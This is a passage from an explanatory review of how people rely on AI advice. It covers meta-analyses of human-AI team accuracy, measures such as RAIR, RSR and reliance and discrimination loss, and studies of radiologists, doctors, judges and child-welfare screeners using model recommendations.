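Here *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, a measure of how widely they vary, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a *g* of 0.5 is a difference of five points.

Teams did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). With the same ten-point standard deviation, the average team would score about six points above the person and two below the better of the two. This second comparison is slightly harsh on teams when the person and the model perform similarly, because the higher of two measured scores tends to be the one that chance has raised more.

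The results behind these averages differed widely between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues report *I*², an estimate of the share of variation between results that is real rather than due to chance. It was 97.7% for the comparison with the better partner and 93.8% for the comparison with people alone. The average is therefore a poor guide to how any particular team will perform.

The best predictor of how the team performed was which partner did better alone. The team beat both partners when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. They cite an experiment that used the same screen for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI,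 which was less than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI.

Part of the pattern may arise because people tend to keep their own answers, which does much more harm when the model is the more accurate partner. With the switching rates that Berger and colleagues found, a team can beat a more accurate person as long as the cases only the person gets right don't outnumber those only the model gets right by more than 1.7 to 1. For the team to beat a more accurate model, the cases only the model gets right can't outnumber those only the person gets right by more than about 1.2 to 1. But people's tendency to keep their own answers can't explain the bird result. People alone were wrong about 19 birds in 100, so to gain nine points they must have accepted the AI's correction on at least nine of those 19, which shows they had some sense of when to follow it.

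Teams did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between fixed options (*g* = −0.27), and seemed to do better than either partner alone when creating content such as text or images (*g* = 0.19). The second figure comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Showing confidence scores or explanations made no significant difference on average.

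Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, reviewed studies of generative AI (systems that produce text or images). They used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the figures, and the agents are meant to repeat the search as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the 2024 review. Teams of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure is worse than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so it isn't good evidence of a decline.

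Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed a comparison between a person and an AI working together and whichever of them did better alone. In the others, the researchers had not tested the AI alone, so they could report that people did better with its help, but not whether they did better than the AI would have done by itself. Developers who test only the model don't find out how well people perform when they use it.

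Results were better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, which the earlier review had not found. *AutoAnalysis* treats these patterns as exploratory, because studies that split the work may differ in other ways. The agents may also have misread papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

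Both reviews cover experiments rather than systems in use. Researchers chose the tasks and usually built their own software, and many participants were students or people recruited online who had never used the model before, so the results may understate what experienced professionals can do. But experimenters often include more of the model's mistakes than users would normally see, which gives people more chances to improve on it. The reviews also had to leave out work that neither a person nor a model can do alone. Averages treat all errors alike, so they may not be a sufficient guide for a hospital that cares more about a missed tumour than a false alarm.

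### Keeping the judgements apart

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, an organisation could use a procedure that doesn't require them to. Berger and colleagues tested one called the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and a model judge each case separately, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the model's advice breaks the tie.

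The researchers ran this procedure on the ten sets of data by pairing up people who had judged the same cases without help, then compared its accuracy with that of people who had seen the model's advice. The procedure was more accurate on all ten sets, by an average of 4.45 points and a range of 0.2 to 6.6. It also did better in 11 of 16 comparisons with people who had received explanations. It did worse in three, all on hotel reviews, where the tiebreaker was little better than chance.

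The tiebreakers did better because they had no first answer to defend. When only the model had been right, they sided with it in 71% of cases, whereas people who saw the advice had switched to it in only 34%. The tiebreakers were worse at catching the model's mistakes. When only the first person had been right, they agreed with that person in 47% of cases, while people who saw the advice had kept their correct answer in 80%. Tiebreaking still gave better results overall because the model was right 77% of the time. In the 100-review example, these rates would give 78.9 correct answers with tiebreaking and 74.8 with advice, compared with 80 for the model alone.

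This accuracy requires extra work. A second person had to judge between about 20% and 49% of the cases, so the procedure used up to one and a half people per case, where advice used one. Some of the gain may come from the additional person. The procedure did worse than advice when the tiebreaker was among the least accurate third. Berger and colleagues suggest giving the job to senior staff, who would then see only the disputed cases. An organisation that mainly fears the model's mistakes has less reason to adopt the procedure. When the model was wrong, the procedure was right about 12 points less often than people with advice, and no second person reviews a mistake that the first person and the model share.

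Another advantage for a developer is that the procedure's results are easier to predict. Because nobody in it responds to advice, Berger and colleagues could calculate its accuracy from stored decisions. A hospital could do the same before buying a model by having several of its own doctors judge a set of held-out cases unaided. The prediction could be wrong if the doctors judge less carefully in daily work, as a first reader might when they know a colleague will settle any disagreement.

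## Measuring how people rely on a model

When people see a model's advice before they decide, researchers can't calculate the result from stored answers. They have to observe what people do with the advice and measure it. There are several ways to do this, and the same person can look too trusting or not trusting enough depending on the method.

The moderator in the earlier example would judge 70 of 100 reviews correctly on her own, and the model she works with is right on 80. They agree on 70 reviews, of which they get 60 right and 10 wrong. On the 30 where they disagree, she follows the model 70% of the time, whichever of them is right.

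| | Follows the model | Keeps her own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model right (20) | 14 | 6 |
| Only the moderator right (10) | 7 | 3 |

She ends with 60 + 14 + 3 = 77 correct decisions and 23 mistakes.

### The common measures

| Measure | Formula | Moderator's result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the model's / all cases | 91/100 = 91% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's answer / initial disagreements | 21/30 = 70% |
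| Over-reliance rate | Wrong predictions followed / all wrong predictions | 17/20 = 85% |
| Under-reliance rate | Correct predictions rejected / all correct predictions | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a correct prediction / cases where only the model was right | 14/20 = 70% |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Correct first answers kept / cases where only the person was right | 3/10 = 30% |

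The agreement fraction includes the 70 reviews on which she and the model would have agreed anyway. A moderator who never looked at the predictions would still have an agreement fraction of 70%. The switch fraction leaves those reviews out, but it counts a switch the same whether the model was right or wrong. If she had accepted all 20 of the model's corrections and only one of its mistakes, her switch fraction would still be 70%, and she would have made 89 correct decisions.

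Where the answer is a number, such as a price, researchers can use the weight of advice:

|final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|

Someone who first values an apartment at $600,000, sees a prediction of $800,000 and settles on $650,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.25. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it doesn't show whether the move was towards the true price. An average of 0.5 could come from people who always go halfway, or from people who copy the model half the time and ignore it otherwise. For yes-or-no questions the weight can only be 0 or 1, so the moderator's average over the 30 disagreements equals her switch fraction, 0.7.

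Over-reliance and under-reliance rates do take correctness into account, but researchers calculate them differently. Raees and Papangelis divide by the number of initial disagreements, and count over-reliance only when someone abandons a correct answer. By their formulas, the moderator's over-reliance is 7/30, or 23%, and her under-reliance is 6/30, or 20%. By the formulas in the table, they are 85% and 7.5%. Most of the difference in over-reliance comes from the ten reviews on which she had already made the same mistake as the model. A reader who sees only an over-reliance rate of 23% in one study and 85% in another can't tell whether the people behaved differently.

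Asking people how much they rely on a model is no substitute for measuring how they respond to its advice. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's ratings of their own reliance explained only 18% of the variation in how often they agreed with the AI's advice.

### Separating good switches from bad ones

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced RAIR and RSR in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*. They objected that when someone follows a correct prediction, the usual rates don't show whether she recognised good advice or already had the same answer. They also saw an ethical difference between a person who makes a mistake because of the model's advice and one who would have made it alone. They therefore ask for an answer, show the advice, ask again, and count only the cases where the first answer and the advice differ.

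RAIR is *a* in the earlier formula for team accuracy, and RSR is 1 − *b*. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad follows both at the same rate, so her RAIR and RSR add up to 100%, as the moderator's do. A total above 100% shows some ability to tell good advice from bad. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, people had a RAIR of 34% and an RSR of 80%, a total of 114%.

Reporting both RAIR and RSR can reveal a trade-off that neither shows alone. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than people who saw highlighted features, and a lower RSR than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

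An overall score for appropriate reliance can mislead in the same way, because if most advice is right, anything that makes people follow more of it will raise the score. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against taking its result as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

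RAIR and RSR leave out the ten shared mistakes, almost half of the moderator's 23. They also don't show how many cases each percentage is based on, and that number can be very small. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), people answered logic questions in batches of six, and the AI was wrong on two questions in each batch. A participant's RSR for a batch was therefore based on at most two answers, and it was undefined for anyone who got both of those questions wrong before seeing the advice.

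### Asking for an answer first

All these measures need the person's own answer, except the agreement fraction and the version of over-reliance and under-reliance in the table. The simplest way to get it is to ask before showing the advice, but at work people often see the advice straight away to save time. Asking first may also change how people rely on the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that people may become anchored to their first answer. The experiment on predicting student dropout showed that a compulsory first answer can also leave people more open to wrong advice. Results from a study that asks first may therefore be a poor guide to how people will rely on a system that doesn't.

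Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, estimated people's reliance on AI without asking them about it. Sixty people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, alternating between blocks without AI help and blocks where the help appeared together with the photograph. The researchers used the unaided blocks to estimate each person's ability and each photograph's difficulty, and from these the chance θ that a given person would classify a given photograph correctly alone.

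Next they estimated α, the chance that the person switches when she and the AI disagree. If the AI's answer is correct, she can end up right either because she knew the answer or because she didn't and switched:

P(correct) = θ + (1 − θ) × α

Suppose a person would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the AI shows the correct answer. Let α be the probability that she adopts the AI's correct answer when she would have been wrong alone. Then 0.6 + 0.4α = 0.8, so α is 0.5. Tejeda and colleagues let α vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of three AIs gave the advice. One AI was less accurate than people, one was about as accurate and one was more accurate.

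As a check on the method, another 75 people answered before seeing the advice, so that every switch from their initial answer was visible. The inferred strategies closely resembled those observed in this group. People also used the advice quite effectively compared with the best possible strategy.

The method can't identify which particular decisions the advice changed. Nor can it distinguish someone who studies the photograph, disagrees with the AI but defers to it anyway from someone who copies the AI without looking, since α is 1 for both. It also needs unaided decisions on similar cases, so a hospital using the method would have to switch the model off some of the time.

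### How much better the moderator could have done

Even a full set of rates doesn't show how many more correct decisions the user could have made. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to measure this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They treat the user as choosing between the model's recommendation and her own unaided answer. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the model's recommendation when the two differ. For the moderator this is 21/30, or 0.7, which again equals her switch fraction.

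Suppose the screen also shows whether the model's confidence is high or low, and that the 30 disagreements divide as follows.

| Model's confidence | Disagreements | Model right | Moderator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Low | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The rational baseline is the best score possible without looking at individual cases. Always following the model scores 80 and always ignoring it scores 70, so the baseline is 80. The rational benchmark is the best expected score for someone who makes full use of the information in each case. She would follow the model in the 18 high-confidence disagreements and trust herself in the other 12, scoring 60 + 17 + 9 = 86. Working together can therefore add at most six correct decisions to the baseline. The appropriate reliance level is the share of disagreements in which she follows the model to reach the benchmark, 18/30 or 0.6.

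The moderator scores 77, nine below the benchmark. To break down this shortfall, Guo and colleagues calculate the score of someone who follows the model exactly as often but chooses the best occasions to do so. She would follow it in 21 disagreements, taking all 18 high-confidence predictions and three of the low-confidence ones. On average, the model would be right on 0.75 of those three, and she would be right on 6.75 of the nine where she kept her own answer. Her score would be 60 + 17 + 0.75 + 6.75 = 84.5.

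Write *R* for the benchmark, *R*₀ for the baseline, *R*ᵐ for the best score at the person's own reliance level and *B* for her actual score. The two losses are

reliance loss = (*R* − *R*ᵐ) / (*R* − *R*₀) = (86 − 84.5) / 6 = 0.25

discrimination loss = (*R*ᵐ − *B*) / (*R* − *R*₀) = (84.5 − 77) / 6 = 1.25

Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Both are expressed as fractions of the possible gain, which is six. They add up to 1.5, and any total above 1 means the person did worse than the baseline.

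The next table compares the moderator with three others who see the same reviews.

| Disagreements in which she follows the model | Reliance level | Score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 with high confidence | 0.6 | 86 | 0 | 0 |
| 18, regardless of confidence | 0.6 | 76 | 0 | 1.67 |
| 21, regardless of confidence | 0.7 | 77 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| All 30 | 1.0 | 80 | 1 | 0 |

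A designer who saw only that the moderator's reliance level was above the ideal 0.6 might warn her to trust the model less. If she did so without getting better at choosing when to rely on it, she would move up a row and lose a point. Most of her loss is in discrimination, so she needs help telling cases apart, such as a more prominent confidence score or explanations that show where the model tends to fail. Large reliance losses need a different remedy, such as telling users how accurate the model is overall or showing them their own scores beside the model's.

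The two losses are not fully independent, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that fixing one will probably affect the other. A discrimination loss of zero also does not prove good judgement. The person in the bottom row has no discrimination loss because she never chooses between the recommendations, and she might choose badly if she tried.

### The problem with hindsight

Guo and colleagues developed this framework because they think the usual definition of appropriate reliance, following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones, leads to contradictions. The moderator got 77 cases right, more than she would have alone but fewer than the model, which suggests that she should have followed it more. Yet 17 of her 23 mistakes came from following wrong predictions, which the usual definition calls over-reliance, so she seems to have relied on the model both too little and too much.

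The usual definition also requires knowledge that nobody has when making the decision. Even the person who scores 86 follows one high-confidence prediction that turns out wrong and rejects three low-confidence ones that turn out right. Her RAIR is 85% and her RSR 90%, though she could not have chosen better with what she knew. Guo and colleagues cite Fok and Weld, who call this grading by outcome and propose grading people's strategy instead. The two ideas are easy to confuse. In the loan study, He and colleagues defined appropriate reliance as relying on a system where it is accurate, "or more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans". Under the second version, relying on the system is appropriate when it is more likely than the person to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong.

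Counting right and wrong choices also gives every misjudgement the same weight. If the model has a 51% chance of being right and the user 49%, ignoring the model lowers the chance of a correct answer by only 2 percentage points. If the chances are 95% and 5%, ignoring it lowers that chance by 90 points. Guo and colleagues therefore measure losses in payoffs. The payoff in the example is the number of correct answers, but a hospital could give a missed tumour more weight than a false alarm.

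### What the framework assumes

The framework requires people to form their own view and consult the model before deciding. If they copy the model without thinking, or never look at it, their reliance level doesn't describe how they weigh the two. The framework also allows only two choices, the person's own answer or the model's, so it doesn't fit someone who settles on a price between the two or chooses a third diagnosis. It doesn't distinguish people who misjudge the model from people who misjudge themselves, although either could cause discrimination loss.

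The benchmark is harder to estimate than the example suggests. Two levels of confidence are easy to tabulate, but every hotel review is different, and no one can calculate how often the model is right on a review that appears only once. Guo and colleagues use two approximations. The first treats each case as its own category, which in effect lets the ideal user know the answers and so sets the benchmark too high. The second groups similar cases together, which sets it too low. With the first approximation, the moderator's benchmark would be 90 instead of 86, her reliance loss 0.1 and her discrimination loss 1.2. Discrimination would still be her main problem, but the possible gain would rise from six to ten.

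A person at work may also know things that are missing from both the data and her first answer, such as what a patient said on the way out, so she could beat a benchmark calculated from the records.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments, using the high version of the benchmark and checking their conclusions with the low one. In Lai and Tan's hotel study, the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The model was so much better than the participants that even an ideal user would have gained little by also considering her own opinion, so there was little chance of observing complementarity in the experiment.

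The reanalysis also compared the screen that stated 87% accuracy with the one that showed a heatmap. Reliance loss was similar, but discrimination loss was smaller with the accuracy figure. Guo and colleagues suggest that the figure helped people recognise when the model was likely to do better than they would. The figure was the same for every review, so it is hard to explain how it could have helped with this. Perhaps people compared the model's overall accuracy with how sure they felt about each review, but the data don't show whether they did.

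The law questions in Bansal and colleagues' study gave a clearer result. People with AI help beat the baseline with every kind of explanation, but they achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Nearly all of the shortfall came from following the AI on the wrong questions. People also followed it somewhat too often, as Bansal and colleagues had suspected, but this accounted for very little of the shortfall, so a general warning to be sceptical would have achieved little.

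In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the case, and others answered before seeing it and then revised. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. In the reanalysis, those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without improving people's choice of when to rely on the AI. This is another reason for researchers to be careful about assuming that asking for a first answer doesn't affect reliance.

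### Equal accuracy from different behaviour

Schoeffer and colleagues show why the accuracy of the final decisions is not enough either. They consider yes-or-no decisions made with the advice in view, where each recommendation is right or wrong and the person either adheres to it or overrides it. Overriding a wrong recommendation adds a correct decision, and overriding a correct one removes one:

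final accuracy = model's accuracy + correct overrides − wrong overrides

The team beats the model only if people override more wrong recommendations than correct ones. The moderator overrides nine predictions, three of them wrong and six correct, so she scores 80 + 3 − 6 = 77.

Other people could reach 77 very differently. One colleague overrides only three predictions, all of them correct. Another overrides 23, catching ten of the model's 20 mistakes but also rejecting 13 correct predictions. If their employer keeps a person in the process as a safeguard, only the second colleague provides one, because the first catches none of the model's mistakes. An employer who compared only their accuracy would think them equally useful and would miss that they need different training.

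The same problem affects comparisons between designs. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that two changes to a screen can improve accuracy equally even if one leads people to override the model more often and the other less often.

An organisation can count overrides without asking for a first answer, if it eventually learns which decisions were right. But an override count gives no information about the cases where people went along with the model. The moderator goes along with 91 predictions, and nobody could tell from the log that the model had changed her mind on only 21 of them.

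### What studies report

Raees and Papangelis examined the measures used in 22 experiments, published between 2020 and 2025, that set out to measure appropriate reliance. Accuracy was the most common, reported in 16. Thirteen experiments reported over-reliance but only eight reported under-reliance, so researchers have paid more attention to people who follow bad advice than to people who reject good advice. Ten reported RAIR, nine reported RSR, eight reported the agreement fraction, eight reported the switch fraction, and one reported the weight of advice.

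In 20 of the 22 papers, at least one experiment had people give an initial answer before they saw the advice. In four, at least one experiment showed people the advice from the start. Most of what researchers know about appropriate reliance therefore comes from a procedure that many workplaces don't use.

Raees and Papangelis sort the studies by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten measure only whether people followed right advice and rejected wrong advice, and ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two follow Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether technology dominates its users. They classify all eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, each right or wrong, as beneficial or detrimental. Their scheme includes the cases that RAIR and RSR leave out. For example, if someone starts with a wrong answer, receives wrong advice that confirms it and still ends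 up right, they classify this as beneficial under-reliance.

Raees and Papangelis call for standard measures. A simpler step would be for every study to publish how often each of those eight combinations occurred. For yes-or-no questions, readers could then calculate any version of every measure in the first table. They would still need the information in each case, such as the model's confidence, to calculate the rational benchmark. The eight counts would not be enough for tasks without a single correct answer, such as drafting a letter with a language model. Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have barely begun to measure reliance on such tasks. Few studies follow the same people over time.

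### Saying "I don't know"

All the measures so far assume that the person gives an answer. At work, people can often decline to answer and instead ask a colleague, order another test or leave a review for someone else. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the language model was almost always wrong.

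In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prepared wrong answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Whether people requested the advice made little difference. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, they declined 1%, compared with 35% without AI.

One of the experiments also recorded confidence. Without AI, people answered correctly 28% of the time, and their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100. With AI, they answered correctly 10% of the time, and their average confidence was 75.9. A measure of reliance would have shown that people followed bad advice, but not that some of them would otherwise have given no answer.

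Marcoccia and colleagues then paid some participants ten cents for each correct answer, took away ten cents for each wrong one, and paid nothing for declining. They expected the AI to weaken the effect of these stakes on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign that it did. With AI available, the stakes led people to ask for advice less often and to answer correctly more often. When a reminder of the payments appeared before every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, still far below the 41% among people without AI.

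Under those payments, answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 50%. No group's accuracy came close to that, so on average people would have done better to decline every question. Even the people without AI, who were right about 30% of the time, answered too readily, and the AI made the problem much worse.

The experiments can't show how often this happens with good advice, because the researchers deliberately used bad advice. When a model is usually right, declining fewer questions may be sensible, so a low rate of "I don't know" isn't necessarily a fault. To find out whether it is, researchers would have to let people answer "I don't know" both with and without the model, and record how often they do so and how accurate their other answers are. Guo and colleagues' framework would also need a third choice besides the two recommendations, with its own payoff, since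 a second opinion takes time but may still be better than a wrong decision.

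## Reliance among doctors, judges and other professionals

Most participants in the experiments described so far were recruited online, earned a few cents per answer and had never done the task before. A radiologist has read thousands of scans, can lose a lawsuit over a single one, and often has information about the patient that the model lacks. She may therefore rely on a model more wisely than a crowdworker would. But she is also busier, and may be too sure of her own judgement to take good advice.

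### Where the evidence comes from

Some researchers give professionals invented or past cases. The researchers know the right answers and can make the model wrong on purpose, which no hospital would allow with real patients. But no one suffers if the professional makes a mistake. *Do as AI say*, an experiment in which physicians judged eight cases on a website, acknowledges that this kind of website captures the risk of a real decision poorly. The website also leaves out the conversations in which doctors exchange information about a patient.

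Other researchers run randomised trials during normal work, where chance determines which patients or defendants a professional handles with the model's help. These trials can show whether the system changed what happened to people, but usually not which recommendations changed a professional's mind.

Records from systems in use show how people behave over months of ordinary work. They are harder to interpret, because the cases in which people overrode the model differ from those in which they followed it. The outcome may also be known for only one possible decision. For example, if a child-welfare office does not investigate a family, it may never learn what an investigation would have found.

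### Radiologists with a model's probabilities

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists through companies that provide remote readings, and asked them to assess old chest X-rays on a screen much like the one they normally use. The radiologists sometimes saw only the image, and sometimes also saw the model's probability for each disease, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the model had used. Most chest diseases have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

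The model was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, but seeing its probabilities did not improve their average accuracy, whereas seeing the clinical history did. Within that average, seeing the probabilities improved diagnoses when the model was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. It also improved diagnoses when the radiologist was unsure and made them worse when the radiologist was confident.

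The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the model's probabilities. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the poor results to two errors. The radiologists gave the model's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain disease, which is odds of 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a faint shadow that raises her estimate to 30%, or odds of 3 to 7, so the shadow has multiplied the odds by about 3.86. The model has picked up the same shadow and also gives 30%. The right answer is still 30%, because the model has added nothing. If she treats its estimate as separate evidence, she multiplies by 3.86 twice:

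1/9 × 3.86 × 3.86 ≈ 1.65

Those odds correspond to a probability of 62%. If she gives the model only half weight, the second factor shrinks to its square root, 1.96, and her estimate is 46%.

Agarwal and colleagues show that a radiologist whose only error was giving the model too little weight would still benefit from seeing its predictions. Crowdworkers in the ChatBench data made the same error, so professional training doesn't seem to prevent it.

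### Doctors and deliberately faulty models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians notice when a model is biased. They gave 457 American hospital clinicians nine written cases of acute respiratory failure and asked how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were in each. Without AI help, the clinicians' diagnoses were 73% accurate. Help from a good model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heatmap showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

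The researchers also used models with a built-in bias, such as a tendency to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, far more than the good models raised it. Heatmaps could have revealed that a model was relying on the wrong information, but accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw them, and the difference between the drops with and without heatmaps was not statistically significant.

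Doctors may eventually find out whether a model is wrong by seeing how their patients fare. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors learn from such outcomes. In the first experiment, 105 doctors treated 60 imaginary patients with a rare disease. An AI system had supposedly labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity to it. For each patient, the doctor saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

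The labels did not predict how well the drug worked. In both groups, 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale of 0 to 100. Yet the doctors gave it to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second. The second rating was almost exactly right, so the labels mainly made doctors overrate the drug for the first group.

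The doctors' treatment choices helped hide the AI's mistake. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover and only 14 of the other 30, because more of the first group got the drug. Anyone who counted only recoveries would conclude that the AI was right. A doctor could see the mistake only by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other. Withholding the drug from 13 of the supposedly insensitive patients would also have meant six or seven fewer recoveries.

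In the second experiment the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to realise this. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among anonymous internet users, so medical training gave no obvious protection. But the doctors had only the label and the outcome, whereas on a ward they would also have the patient's history, published research and the opinions of colleagues.

### Time pressure

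Professionals often have to decide faster than they would like. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images. The experts first judged the images alone, then did so again two weeks later with a model's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

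The model's help improved the estimates overall and partly offset the harm from hurrying. But in about 7% of the 560 assisted estimates, an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing bad advice. Rosbach and colleagues use this rate as their measure of automation bias, and cite earlier studies in other medical fields that found rates of 6% to 11%.

The 7% rate is a share of all the estimates, including those where the model was right and no such mistake was possible. The rate must be higher among the cases where only the pathologist would have been right. But people who judge the same image twice don't always give the same answer, so some of the 7% may have changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

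Time limits did not make these reversals more frequent, but they made the resulting errors larger. When hurried, the experts moved their estimates further towards the model's, but still gave slightly more weight to their own first estimates. More experienced experts relied on the model less, as did those who had been more confident when working alone. The findings about time pressure may not apply to other tasks, since Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced that reliance.

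### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that AI assistance can work in routine care comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 Swedish women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Sweden, and half of the women had this standard reading. For the other half, a model gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score and the model's marks on suspicious areas.

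Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with the model found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, while radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms rose from 1.4% to 1.5% of women screened. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which are found between screenings after a mammogram that seemed clear.

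Gommers and colleagues published these results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the group screened with the model and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This is good evidence that screening with the model is not much worse than standard reading, but not that it reduces interval cancers. Screening with the model caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and both cleared the same share of healthy women.

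The MASAI trial changed both who read each mammogram and what the readers saw, so it can't separate the benefit of the model's marks from the benefit of having a second radiologist read the riskiest cases. It also doesn't show how often radiologists dismissed a correct mark or accepted a wrong one. These gaps matter less to a hospital that plans to adopt the whole procedure, since the trial tested it as it would be used.

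### Judges and risk scores

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomised whether a judge saw a risk score before deciding on bail. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and record to estimate the risk that he will miss a court date or be arrested again. It came with a recommendation either to release him on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail.

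When a judge requires cash bail, no one learns what the defendant would have done if released on his signature. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) shows that randomisation can get round this problem. In an invented example, a judge without the score releases 70 of 100 defendants on their signature, and 56 stay out of trouble while 14 do not. With the score, she releases 80 of another 100, and 62 stay out of trouble while 18 do not.

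Because chance determined which cases came with a score, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the score, the judge released six more of these people per 100 cases, so she required bail unnecessarily six fewer times. She also released four more people who then got into trouble. Overall, she made two fewer mistakes with the score, although the total number of mistakes is unknown.

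In the trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had earlier analyzed the same trial and found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the score automatically would have led to worse decisions than leaving them to the judge. This result is an exception to the experiments in which the model did better alone, but it comes from one county and a simple score.

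### Child-welfare screeners

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unplanned test of professional judgement. County staff answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on public records. After the county began using the model, researchers discovered that the system had miscalculated some of the scores.

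*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores shown to county staff with the correct scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the model, so they were not ignoring it.

The doctors in Vinas and colleagues' experiment had no information about a patient except the faulty label, but the screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could look at the family's records. A score that was much too low would conflict with what they had just heard or read. This difference may explain why the screeners resisted bad advice and the doctors did not. The screeners may still have made some wrong decisions, and they might not have noticed a fault that also corrupted the information they checked.

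### Reviewing default judgments

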